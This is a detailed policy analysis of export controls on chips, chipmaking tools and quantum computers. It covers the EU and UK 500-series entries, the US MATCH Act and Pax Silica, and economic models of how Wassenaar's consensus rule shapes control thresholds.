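On balance, the Commission's reading is defensible for the 26 member states that belong to Wassenaar, but weak for Cyprus, which does not. The most likely challenger is a company that has lost a sale, because the governments asked for the controls. If a company won, the EU would lose its uniform controls, but each member state could still put the items on its national list under Article 9.

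### Later additions in the EU and Britain

Regulation 2026/2288, which took effect on 20 November 2026, added to the 500 series again. According to AEB, the additions under 3B501, the entry for chipmaking tools, include machines that deposit molybdenum and ruthenium, two metals used for fine wiring in chips. Entry 3A501 now also covers semiconductor power switches and certain rotary encoders, which measure the angle of a turning shaft.

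The encoders and switches have little to do with quantum computing or AI chips. Their inclusion suggests that EU governments now regularly use the 500 series for proposals that fail at Wassenaar, and not just once to clear the backlog of 2022 to 2024.

Britain had controlled some of the items since 2024, and on 16 December 2025 it introduced 500-series entries similar to the EU's, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies*. The EU had introduced its entries a month earlier. Britain left the EU's dual-use system in 2021, but the EU list still applies to exports from Northern Ireland, so any difference between the two lists would mean different controls within the United Kingdom.

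On 23 October 2026 the British government announced further changes to its export controls in the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026). It proposed to implement the regimes' 2025 decisions and, separately, to update controls on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials. It attributed the second set of changes to Britain's "wider international commitments". The government expected to put the regulations before Parliament in November and bring them into force in early December. The notice does not give the technical parameters, but the fields closely match those in the EU's November update.

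### How the EU's thresholds compare

For chipmaking tools, the EU turned a Dutch control into a common one. The Wassenaar formula, with its factor of 0.35, leaves immersion lithography machines just outside the control. The new entry 3B501.f uses a factor of 0.25:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometres

Immersion machines now meet the 45-nanometre test, but they need a licence only if their overlay error is 1.50 nanometres or less, as in the Dutch rules of 2023. The older entry remains in the EU list because it comes from Wassenaar, so exporters must apply two versions of the same formula.

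The EU's 2025 entry for AI chips, 3A501.a.16, covers those with a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more. The United States defines TPP in the same way but sets its threshold at 4,800, and it also controls some less powerful chips with a high performance density. The EU entry has no test for performance density and no lower level.

| Chip | TPP | Above the US thresholds? | Above the EU threshold of 2025? |
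|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | No | No |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | Yes | No |
| Nvidia H100 | About 15,800 | Yes | Yes |

Without a density test, a designer could also avoid the EU control by using several smaller chips. However, the EU entry covers more destinations. It applies to exports to every country outside the EU, although general permits can cover sales to close partners. A companion entry, 4A507, extends the control to computers containing the listed chips.

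The EU text contains an apparent copying error. According to a technical note, a chip reaches the threshold of 6,000 with 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure is correct (750 × 8 = 6,000), but the 16-bit figure should be 375 trillion. The stated 300 trillion gives 4,800 (300 × 16), which is the American threshold. The drafters seem to have adapted the American note and updated only one of its two examples.

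The mistake affects Nvidia's A100, which performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and so needs a licence according to the example but not according to the formula. The formula should prevail, because the entry sets the threshold at 6,000 and the note only illustrates it. Still, an exporter who relied on the example would wrongly conclude that the A100 needs a licence.

The EU also kept the old Wassenaar entry for "Neural network integrated circuits" and added a reference from it to the new one. The reference leaves unclear whether a chip with a TPP below 6,000 can still fall under the old entry. An exporter of an A100 therefore has to check the chip against both the precise TPP threshold and the old entry's four undefined words.

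The gap between the EU and US chip controls may have narrowed since. The Brussels Times reported that the 2026 update adds chips with one or more digital processing units, the term entry 3A501.a.16 uses for AI processors.

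## Do controls agreed outside the arrangement work as well as a common list?

Most participating states now control the blocked items through rules agreed outside the arrangement. At least 33 of the 42 control quantum computers, for example. But these controls took 21 months or more to spread from the first country to the whole EU, and they vary more between countries than Wassenaar entries do. Their effect on China is harder to judge, both because nearly all the evidence concerns chipmaking tools and because Chinese buyers stocked up before the rules took effect.

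Specialists call these controls plurilateral, meaning that a group of willing states adopts matching rules without every member of a wider body agreeing. Since 2022, most of the blocked items would realistically have had no shared control without them, though they look weak compared with a common list that works.

### Coverage

The best public record of which countries control which items is the table the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps for License Exception IEC, its licence waiver for countries with equivalent controls. The version dated 2 December 2024 adds Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia to the September version. A Dutch laboratory therefore no longer needs a licence for an American quantum computer, provided BIS has also updated the date in its regulations.

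The EU then extended the controls to all its members in November 2025. The last column below counts the 26 EU countries in the arrangement, the United States, and the non-EU countries in the BIS table.

| Item | Countries BIS accepted by 17 September 2024 | By 2 December 2024 | Participating states with the control after November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers | 10 | 14 | 33 |
| Scanning electron microscopes | 10 | 14 | 33 |
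| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | 10 | 13 | 32 |
| Cryogenic cooling systems | 4 | 6 | 29 |
| 3D printers for metal | 3 | 5 | 29 |

The figures in the last column are minimums. The BIS table omits India, Türkiye, South Africa, Mexico, Argentina, South Korea, Switzerland, Ukraine and Russia. They may still have controls, because BIS lists only controls it has judged equivalent and this version of the table is two years old. But a Wassenaar entry would have committed all nine countries to controls, at least politically, and nothing comparable commits them now.

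Cyprus is outside the arrangement but has to apply the EU list like any other member state. Taiwan, also outside the arrangement, is not in the BIS table, but it has made a broader promise to the United States. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, Article 5.2 of their trade agreement obliges Taiwan to write the American foreign direct product rule into its own export regulations. China, the main target of the chip controls, would be outside either system.

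For controls on chipmaking tools, which states take part matters more than how many do, so Japan's participation matters more than Malta's. American, Dutch and Japanese companies together hold over 90% of the world market for these tools, according to *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Those three governments can therefore control most of the supply without India or Mexico. Controls on quantum computers probably need more countries to take part, since laboratories and start-ups in many countries build them.

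### Speed

Spain's national list of May 2023 may have included quantum computers, but the first control clearly tied to them is France's, from February 2024. The table gives the delay from both dates.

| Quantum computer control takes effect in | Months after France | Months after Spain |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom (April 2024) | 2 | 11 |
| United States (September 2024) | 7 | 16 |
| EU as a whole (November 2025) | 21 | 30 |

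After a Wassenaar plenary, governments start adopting the agreed controls from the same date and finish fairly close together. The United States took about eight months to adopt four of the controls agreed in December 2021. The EU took just over eleven months for the 2024 decisions and nearly twelve for the 2025 decisions, for which Britain also planned to take about twelve. *Export Controls the Keys to Forging a Transatlantic Tech Shield*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, also puts the usual EU update at about a year. So the slowest of the three normally finishes a few months after the fastest, whereas the EU's quantum control came 19 months after Britain's.

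But this comparison makes the common list look faster than it is, because it counts time only from the plenary's decision. The negotiation before that can take up to three years. Wassenaar's members were discussing quantum technology in October 2022, and the EU control took effect 37 months later. An ordinary Wassenaar proposal that needed the full three years, plus a year for national law, would have taken longer.

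Delay is most harmful when buyers can see a control coming. Just Security reports that Chinese companies rushed to stockpile older immersion machines between the allies' understanding of January 2023 and September 2024, when the Dutch began requiring licences for them. It describes the machines as unlicensed until then, which is slightly too strong, because the United States claimed jurisdiction over some of the sales. A common list would not have prevented the rush either, because the arrangement publishes its decisions each December and European exporters usually have most of a year before they need a licence.

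### Consistency

In early 2024, national control lists in Europe were diverging. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024) reported that member states were updating their lists without much coordination. The Commission warned of "the risk of an incoherent patchwork" and of "forum shopping", in which goods leave the EU through a member state that does not control them. More than half of the member states had controls beyond the common list, according to WorldECR.

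The common EU entries of November 2025 seem to have reduced the problem. Seven EU countries had adopted national lists for emerging technologies, but the Commission's compilation of July 2026 contains lists from only three, as Global Sanctions reports:

| Country | What its national list covers |
|---|---|
| Spain | Chipmaking and inspection equipment; quantum computers; 3D printers for energetic materials such as explosives; ammonium nitrate; surveillance systems |
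| Netherlands | Equipment for lithography, deposition, etching and measurement, with related software and technology |
| Finland | High-performance chips, such as graphics processors, and computers that contain them |

The other four governments probably decided that the common entries had made their national lists redundant. The three remaining national lists partly overlap with the EU list, so someone exporting a quantum computer from Spain still has to check two lists. Any gaps are now mostly where one state wants a wider definition than the rest.

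Countries that share a control list can still have different export laws. The same list binds all 27 EU countries, but each can choose whether to require a licence for an unlisted item that the exporter suspects is meant for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, lists 15 countries with this requirement and 11 without it, including Germany, France and the Netherlands. Belgium has it only in Flanders and Wallonia.

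Governments also differ in how they decide on licence applications, and no list, inside or outside the arrangement, removes that difference. EU countries authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024 and refused 487 transactions, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). China was the largest destination, with 25% of the total, or about €19 billion. Most of these goods were probably harmless, but a control only requires a government to review a sale, and the government may well approve it. CSET says governments often grant licences to export chipmaking tools to China.

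### Tool sales to China after 2022

The controls did not cut China off from foreign chipmaking tools. ASML's sales to China rose from about €2.9 billion in 2022, or 14% of its revenue, to about €10 billion in 2024, or 36%, according to its accounts. The company expects China's share to be about 20% in 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

Little of the increase can be confidently attributed to the controls. Fear of tighter rules gave Chinese companies a reason to buy early, but they were also building many factories for older types of chip, for which most machines needed no licence, and ASML had a backlog of Chinese orders from before the controls. The later fall in China's share is just as hard to interpret, because ASML's revenue elsewhere grew quickly with demand for AI chips. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*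 (2026) reported in October that a proposed American ban could cost the company up to $9 billion in sales. If that is an annual figure, Chinese demand has shrunk much less than the fall in its share suggests.

### Have foreign companies replaced American ones?

The main commercial argument against acting alone is backfilling, which happens when a foreign company takes over sales that an American company has had to give up. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that American restrictions have pushed Chinese chipmakers to "design out" American tools in favour of Chinese and third-country ones. American toolmakers then lose revenue and have less to spend on research.

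The Vandenberg Coalition, an American advocacy group, points out in its *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) that China has imported hundreds of Dutch immersion lithography machines. Supporters of tighter controls use this example most often. The imports show a serious gap in the controls, but they are not backfilling, because no American company makes these machines, so ASML did not take the sales from an American rival.

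Backfilling is more plausible for machines that deposit, etch and clean, where Tokyo Electron and Screen compete directly with American companies. Even there, a Chinese factory that replaces an American machine with a Chinese one may be following Beijing's industrial policy, which subsidised domestic toolmakers for years before October 2022. The controls gave factories another reason to switch and made it hard to deny that American supply was unreliable. To separate the effect of the controls from that of industrial policy, a researcher would have to compare market shares in controlled and uncontrolled types of tool, before and after each rule. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* assembles company data for this debate and says that participants too often argue without any.

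A common list would limit backfilling among its members better than separate national lists only if all the members refused the same sales. Wassenaar has never required them to do so.

### China's chip output

Chinese factories can already make fairly advanced chips with their immersion machines. In August 2023 Huawei began selling a phone with a processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC at roughly the 7-nanometre level. The Dutch licensing rules took effect a few days later, so they could not have prevented it. A fair test of the allied controls has to exclude chips made on machines that China bought before the controls applied.

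The clearest restraint on Chinese chipmaking is the lack of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which were on the Wassenaar list. But the listing kept them out of China only because the Dutch government, under heavy pressure from the United States, refused ASML an export licence.

The controls have hardly slowed China in older types of chip, and the allies did not design them to. Just Security expects China to overtake Taiwan in 2027 as the largest producer of "foundational" chips, the kind found in cars and refrigerators.

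American politicians make larger claims about how much the tools matter. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill on them in April 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that China could not make its own chips without foreign machines and probably would not be able to for years (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026). His claim is too strong for chips in general but reasonable for the most advanced ones.

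Smuggling further limits the effect of the chip controls. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December 2026 that smugglers take computers containing its chips into China. Weak enforcement also limits rules that many countries share. According to WorldECR, Ukraine's president said that Russia used 549 weapon systems containing nearly 103,000 foreign components in one night's attack in October 2025. Many of those parts were probably too ordinary to be covered by the Wassenaar lists, but most came from countries that had joined the sanctions on Russia.

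The tool controls have probably made the most advanced chips slower and more expensive for China to produce, but have not stopped its total output from growing. They would have worked better if all three governments had acted on the same day and covered the older immersion machines from the start.

### Legitimacy and the danger to the arrangement

China objects that small groups of rich countries have no right to decide who may buy technology. In December 2021 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on cooperation in the peaceful uses of technology. The resolution urged states not to keep restrictions that conflict with their treaty obligations, and most Western countries voted against it. The vote came before the invasion of Ukraine and the chip controls, so China was already objecting to the established regimes, including Wassenaar, and a common list would not have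 satisfied it.

SIPRI makes a narrower version of this objection. The regimes' controls apply to every destination and rest on shared security reasons, and SIPRI believes that controls aimed at one country, or adopted for purely strategic reasons, endanger the legitimacy of export controls in general. This is a fair criticism of the American chip rules, but it applies much less to the EU and British 500 series, whose entries name no country.

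SIPRI argues that outside controls disrupt work the regimes have built up over decades, such as evaluating technology together and sharing information. Yet it credits Wassenaar with giving governments a forum to discuss quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing before they adopted controls at home. So far the outside lists have depended on the arrangement more than they have damaged it. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2024)25* (2024) still called multilateral agreement the "first best way" to develop strong controls.

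Once governments expect to adopt the controls outside the arrangement anyway, they might send fewer experts to Vienna and make fewer compromises there. The American travel restrictions of March 2025 were a step in that direction, though the outside controls did not cause them.

### Dependence on Washington

Much of the coordination on chips depended on American pressure. The Dutch government criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but followed with its own controls the same year (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). The Commission concluded that individual member states are exposed to such pressure when the EU has no common voice.

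A system that one country leads also suffers when that country changes its policy. According to SIPRI, the United States under President Trump has bargained with export controls in trade talks with China. An ally that restricts its own companies at American request cannot be sure that Washington will not allow China to buy something better a few months later, as it did with Nvidia's H200. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* found no substantive update to the American chip and tool controls after December 2024, but the remote-access rule of November 2026 has since updated them.

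The blocked items are much less exposed to this problem. Spain, France and Britain controlled some of them before the United States did, and the EU entries would remain in force if Washington repealed its own controls. Allies wrote these controls into their own law, using texts they had helped negotiate. They have had less influence over the chip rules, which Washington wrote first and then asked them to match.

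Some Americans think pressure on allies works and want more of it. McGuire (2025) told a House committee that controls on foreign-made goods had proved effective, and recommended suspending allies' exemptions until they adopt fully matching restrictions.

### Retaliation

Since 2023, China has imposed its own export controls on critical minerals and the technology to process them, first in response to American technology restrictions and later to American tariffs. It has also used such controls against Japan over remarks about Taiwan, and has imposed restrictions on some European companies. According to SIPRI, these measures disrupted supply chains and gave China detailed information about which foreign companies depend on its products.

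In April 2026 China added regulations against foreign laws that apply inside its territory. They let the government forbid companies operating in China to comply with such laws, so ASML could be unable to obey both an American rule and Chinese law. Just Security argues that matching allied controls would remove China's excuse for such orders, because the United States would no longer need to apply its own law to Dutch machines. That may help ASML's legal position, but it would probably not deter China from retaliating, since China punished Japan for remarks by the Japanese prime minister.

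A common list spreads responsibility over 42 governments, so no single one is an obvious target for retaliation. China has less reason to punish Slovenia for an entry that India also accepted. Controls agreed outside the arrangement have only part of this advantage. The EU list gives the Netherlands 26 partners, but the controls on chipmaking tools still leave it exposed to retaliation, along with Japan and the United States.

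### The proposal to make allies match

The MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware, would back American pressure on allies with a statutory deadline. Members of both houses of Congress introduced versions of it in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026), the bill would give allies 150 days to adopt restrictions comparable to American ones on exporting and servicing chipmaking tools. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment.

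The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, according to a summary by ModernAction, a website that tracks bills. This is why some accounts give the deadline as 240 days. The United States could ease its controls for an ally that matched them, and reimpose them if the ally later weakened its own. A U.S. House draft of the *MATCH Act* (2026) also requires a report naming the supplier countries that have not adopted the controls.

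License Exception IEC and the MATCH Act both reward countries that adopt equivalent rules. But refusing would be much worse for a country under the MATCH Act, because it would lose control over part of its own exports rather than just wait longer for American goods. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the bill's aim as closing gaps that let China buy from non-American suppliers and put American producers at a disadvantage, so its motive is partly commercial.

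The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the bill went "way too far". If Congress passed it, he said, the Netherlands would ask the US administration not to enforce it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. These governments already restrict chipmaking tools, and they object mainly to the United States deciding how far the restrictions go.

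In July congressional leaders moved to include the bill and two others on chip exports in the annual defence bill, which China condemned (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, endorsed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). By then negotiators had softened the rule on servicing restricted tools in China from a ban to a licence requirement. But the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego called the bill too broad, and on 8 December IO+ reported that it might be delayed until the next year (2026, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*).

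### Is there a successor grouping?

Several American writers want a small regime for chipmaking tools, or "CoCom 2.0". Just Security suggests the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as its first members, with Wassenaar continuing alongside it. The STRIDE Act, which the same House committee approved in April, would direct the State Department to seek shared objectives with allies on semiconductor controls. A 1951 American law also backed the original CoCom by threatening to cut off American aid to countries that let controlled goods reach the Soviet bloc.

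This group would include the suppliers that matter. But nobody has founded it, and SIPRI noted in June 2026 that proposals for alternatives to the regimes had won little support. The group's proposed members would also have to choose a decision rule. If they chose consensus, the Netherlands could block a control it considered too broad, and Washington would again have to apply pressure.

The nearest thing to a new organisation is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for AI. *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that it had 24 members by June 2026, including the Netherlands and Germany. The EU joined the same month, though the Commission stressed that the founding declaration is not legally binding. France has been one of the sharpest critics. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports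 that in August a draft American letter warned 35 partner countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework.

In November ten countries signed a San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). India and South Korea are missing from the BIS table, and four of the ten are outside Wassenaar, so the group includes governments that the matching controls have not reached. The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not sign.

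The Pax Silica declaration sets up five working groups to coordinate the protection of technology but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Its reported terms do not include a common control list. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) raises doubts about how members will pay for and monitor their commitments, including a proposed $250 million fund. Governments could use Pax Silica to negotiate common thresholds, but for now exporters still have to look up thresholds in national and EU lists.

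## Why do states accept a veto, and what does it do to a threshold?

Under the consensus rule, any participating state can stop a change that all the others want. A government that accepts this rule makes its own proposals harder to pass, but the others cannot outvote it. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1960s, usually under the name of unanimity. Unanimity requires every member to agree, while consensus requires only that nobody objects, but an objecting state can block a decision under either rule.

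### The trade-off behind a decision rule

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic account in their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). The main argument is in chapter 6, available online as Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They imagine a person choosing a decision rule for a group of N people. The rule is a number K, the number of members who must agree before the group acts. It affects two kinds of cost:

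- External costs, C(K), are the harm the person expects from decisions that others take against their wishes. These costs fall as K rises, and reach zero when K = N, because the person can then block anything harmful.
- Decision costs, D(K), are the time and effort of reaching agreement, including the value of good agreements that the group never reaches. They rise with K, and rise steeply as K approaches N.

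The person should choose the number of required votes, K, that minimizes the sum of external costs, C(K), and decision costs, D(K). At that point, requiring one more vote would raise decision costs by as much as it lowers external costs.

If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always choose unanimity, Buchanan and Tullock argue in Econlib's *The Rule of Unanimity*. If only that time and effort mattered, the best rule would be to let one person decide, according to Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*. The American chip controls of October 2022 were close to the second case. Washington acted quickly because it asked nobody else to agree, and foreign companies bore some of the cost.

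Decision costs rise steeply near unanimity because members become impossible to replace. If a proposal needs 28 votes out of 42, its supporters can turn from a member who asks for too much to another. If it needs all 42, each member can demand a large concession for its consent, and Buchanan and Tullock expected the most stubborn to gain the most. They thought that bargaining costs in a large group "might approach infinity". The talks at Wassenaar are confidential, but there is no public sign that Russia has asked for anything in return for its consent. A state can cause the same deadlock by refusing outright.

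Buchanan and Tullock thought the best voting rule depends on the subject. They expected people to insist on something close to unanimity where a decision could take away rights they already had. Their example is a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot of land and may need the consent of nearly all the neighbours. For ordinary public services, they expected people to accept a lower threshold.

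By this reasoning, a seller has only a moderate interest in a veto over the Wassenaar list, because an outvoted state would have to require licences for the new item but could approve every application. CoCom's members had more to fear from a new item, because other members could then block their sales. A state that expects the others to refuse it goods has a stronger reason to want a veto than a seller does, and Russia had been CoCom's main target until a few years before it joined Wassenaar.

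### The odds with 42 members

Suppose each of the 42 participating states independently accepts a proposal with probability p. The chance that all of them accept it is p⁴², which is about 66% if p is 99% and about 12% if p is 95%. The states submitted 105 proposals in 2022, so they would have adopted about 69 in the first case and 12 in the second.

The table compares unanimity with two weaker requirements.

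| Chance that each state accepts | All 42 accept | At least 41 accept | At least 28 accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 66% | 93% | Almost 100% |
| 95% | 12% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 1% | 7% | Almost 100% |
| 95%, but one state always objects | 0% | 12% | Almost 100% |

The last row is the closest to Wassenaar's position since 2022. With one determined objector, unanimity always fails, however willing the other 41 states are. A rule that ignores a single objection helps less than one might expect, because all 41 must still agree. Under a two-thirds rule, the objector makes little difference.

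These figures are only illustrations, because governments do not decide independently. They see much of the same evidence, and the experts rewrite a proposal during the year to meet objections. The 26 EU countries also coordinate their positions. If those 26 always acted as one, there would be only 17 separate decisions. If each was 95% likely to be a yes, the chance of agreement would rise from 12% to 42%. If all 42 governments always reached the same conclusion, the chance would be 95%.

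Rivalry between states makes consensus less likely. A state may object to a proposal because its rivals support it, and improving the technical wording will not remove that objection.

### Which thresholds can move

A veto has a more specific effect when members are choosing a number. Suppose that five countries maintain a common control on AI models, which applies to any model trained with more than a certain number of operations. A low threshold is strict, because it covers more models. The five members prefer different values:

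| Member | Preferred threshold (operations) |
|---|---|
| A | 10²³ |
| B | 10²⁴ |
| C | 10²⁴ |
| D | 10²⁵ |
| E | 10²⁶·⁵ (about 3.2 × 10²⁶) |

Assume that each member likes a threshold better the closer it is to its own, measured in powers of ten. Whether the members can change an existing threshold then depends on how many votes they need:

| Votes needed | Existing thresholds that cannot move |
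|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Anything from 10²³ to 10²⁶·⁵ |
| 4 of 5 | Anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ |
| 3 of 5 | Only 10²⁴ |

If the threshold is 10²⁶, for example, A, B, C and D all want to lower it. E can stop them under unanimity but not under the other two rules. If the threshold is 10²⁴·⁵, three members want it lower and two want it higher. Neither side has four votes, so the threshold moves only if three are enough.

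The same reasoning applies to any number of members. If n states have preferred values x₁ to xₙ, ordered from lowest to highest, and a change needs k votes, where k is more than half of n, then a threshold between xₙ₋ₖ₊₁ and xₖ cannot move. For 42 states and a two-thirds rule, this range runs from the 15th to the 28th preferred value. Under unanimity it runs from x₁ to x₄₂, so only the two most extreme states matter. If E changed its preference to 10³⁰ in the earlier example, the range under unanimity would extend to 10³⁰, but the range under the four-vote rule would stay the same.

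The starting value also has a lasting effect under unanimity. Suppose the five members begin with a threshold of 10²⁷. They all want it lower, but E will not accept anything below 10²⁶, because that would be further from its preferred value than 10²⁷ is. The threshold can therefore fall no lower than about 10²⁶, which is ten times higher than D wants and a thousand times higher than A wants.

Having no entry is like having an infinitely high threshold. The five members in the example could agree to create an entry because they all want some control. If one of them preferred no control, the unanimity rule would result in no entry. For most of the items blocked at Wassenaar, at least one member prefers no control.

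A veto can block loosening as well as tightening. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁴ and, after a few years of progress, each member's preferred threshold has risen tenfold. A, the strictest member, now prefers 10²⁴, so it can veto an increase that the other four want. If three votes were enough, the members could raise the threshold to 10²⁵, but under unanimity they have to wait until A also finds 10²⁴ too low.

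### The arrangement's own computer threshold

The Wassenaar states have repeatedly had to loosen their main threshold for computers. The threshold is expressed in adjusted peak performance (APP), a measure the states adopted in December 2005. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), APP replaced an older measure expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second.

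An exporter calculates APP by first taking each processor's peak speed in teraflops, counting only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies this speed by 0.9 for a vector processor, which is designed to work on long rows of numbers at once, or by 0.3 for any other type, then adds up the results to get a total in weighted teraflops (WT). A server with 32 ordinary processors of 3 teraflops each has an APP of 32 × 3 × 0.3 = 28.8 WT. With processors of 4 teraflops, it would have 38.4 WT.

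| Plenary | Computers need a licence above | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 WT | First value in the new measure |
| 2009 | 1.5 WT | 2.0 times |
| 2011 | 3 WT | 2.0 times |
| 2013 | 8 WT | 2.7 times |
| 2015 | 12.5 WT | 1.6 times |
| 2016 | 16 WT | 1.3 times |
| 2017 | 29 WT | 1.8 times |
| 2021 | 70 WT | 2.4 times |

The Federal Register records these changes in the American rules implementing each round, including *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). In 16 years, with Russia a member throughout, the states raised the threshold seven times, to 93 times its original value, so it doubled about every two and a half years.

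The states could agree because they all saw that computers once considered powerful had become ordinary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that large servers with 32 processors were approaching the 29 WT threshold and would probably exceed it with the next generation of chips. Banks, hospitals and genetic researchers wanted these servers for their databases. The states chose a new threshold of 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth". The bureau expected the number of licence applications to stay the same, because the new threshold only kept pace with the technology.

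Other outdated entries have lasted much longer. In the same 2021 round, the states removed a control on technical data for four manufacturing processes. They had not changed its parameters since 1996, although manufacturers had come to use the processes for golf clubs and cars. BIS does not mention a dispute over this entry, so it may have survived under consensus without any state defending it, because the states had not got round to removing it.

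National procedures also slow the loosening of controls. American law requires a report to Congress 60 days before the government raises the computer threshold. The increase to 70 WT therefore took effect in the United States only on 14 March 2023, 15 months after the plenary. In 2017 American exporters waited about six weeks longer for the new computer threshold than for most of the other changes in the *Wassenaar Arrangement 2016 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2017).

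The states left the threshold unchanged from 2022 to 2024. They do not seem to have raised it in 2025 either, since AEB's overview of the resulting EU update does not mention a change. If the old trend had continued, the threshold would have reached about 220 WT by December 2025.

The threshold has now gone unchanged for almost five years, the longest gap so far, but this does not prove that Russia vetoed a change. The states had twice before left it alone for four years, from 2005 to 2009 and from 2017 to 2021. Russia buys computers, so it would gain from a higher threshold. Other governments have more reason to object, since a higher threshold could make it easier for Russia to buy powerful machines from countries that have not imposed sanctions on it.

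Raising a threshold also does not help if the measure is wrong. Adjusted peak performance (APP) ignores calculations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, which AI chips mainly use, so a chip can be excellent for training AI models and still have a modest APP. The states have changed the measure before, in 2005. The EU and the United States now measure AI chips by total processing performance, but the Wassenaar list still has no entry that uses it.

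### When nobody can enforce a vote

Governments can often refuse to accept a group's decision when they are on the losing side, whereas Buchanan and Tullock assumed that the losing side has to accept it. Maggi and Morelli (2006) argue in *Self-Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* that this ability to refuse explains why unanimity is so common among international bodies.

In the working paper behind the article, Maggi and Morelli (2003) describe a group of N countries that repeatedly decide whether to take a joint action. The action works only if all of them take part, and then each receives a benefit B. Taking part costs a supporter θL, which is less than B, and an opponent θH, which is more than B. No country knows in advance which side it will be on in future decisions.

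The action is worthwhile for the group as a whole if the supporters' gains are at least as large as the opponents' losses. This is the case if the share of supporters is at least:

(θH − B) ÷ (θH − θL)

Suppose B = 1, θL = 0.5 and θH = 2. A supporter gains 0.5 from the action, and an opponent loses 1. The formula gives a threshold of two thirds, so 42 countries should act if at least 28 are in favor. Each country would accept this rule in advance because it expects to gain more from the decisions it wins than it loses from the others.

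But when a country is outvoted, it is tempted to ignore the result. By staying out it avoids the cost of 2 and gives up the benefit of 1, so it gains 1. The others can respond by ending their cooperation. The country will therefore comply only if:

θH − B ≤ δ ÷ (1 − δ) × U

Here U is the average value of each future decision to a member, and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a government gives the next decision compared with today's. If U is 0.25, δ must be at least 0.8. Governments that expect to lose office soon, or that rarely decide anything together, will have a lower δ.

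If the condition fails, raising the requirement from 28 votes to 35 or 41 does not help, because an outvoted country gains just as much by staying out. Only unanimity removes the incentive to stay out, since every country that has to act has already agreed to. The best rule is therefore either the ideal majority or unanimity.

Maggi and Morelli find that similar countries are more likely to be able to use majority voting. Such countries agree often, which makes unanimity easier to work with, but they also gain more from cooperating, so each has more to lose by ignoring a vote. They also find that a body may do best with unanimity for sensitive questions and majority voting for technical ones, because an outvoted country has less reason to defy a decision that does it little harm.

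### Does the arrangement fit the model?

Wassenaar fits the model's central assumption well, since nobody can enforce its decisions. If the other 41 states had voted to control quantum computers, Russia could have left them off its national list. The members' interests also differ widely, which in the model makes majority voting harder to sustain.

But the other states could achieve much of what they wanted without Russia's compliance. In the basic model, one absent country ruins the joint action, but an export control can still work if the main suppliers apply it, as with chipmaking tools. Many governments also wanted to keep these goods from Russia itself, which they could do without its help.

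A second version of Maggi and Morelli's model covers actions that do not need every member. Without enforcement, the best available arrangement for such actions is a "coalition of the willing", in which the countries that voted yes go ahead if there are enough of them. The parallel controls since 2023 follow this pattern closely.

Even this version leaves out a serious problem with export controls, because it assumes that countries outside the coalition receive no benefit. A country that does not control an item may share the security benefit, and its companies may take over the sales that others give up. A government that favors a control in principle can therefore still prefer to let other countries apply it.

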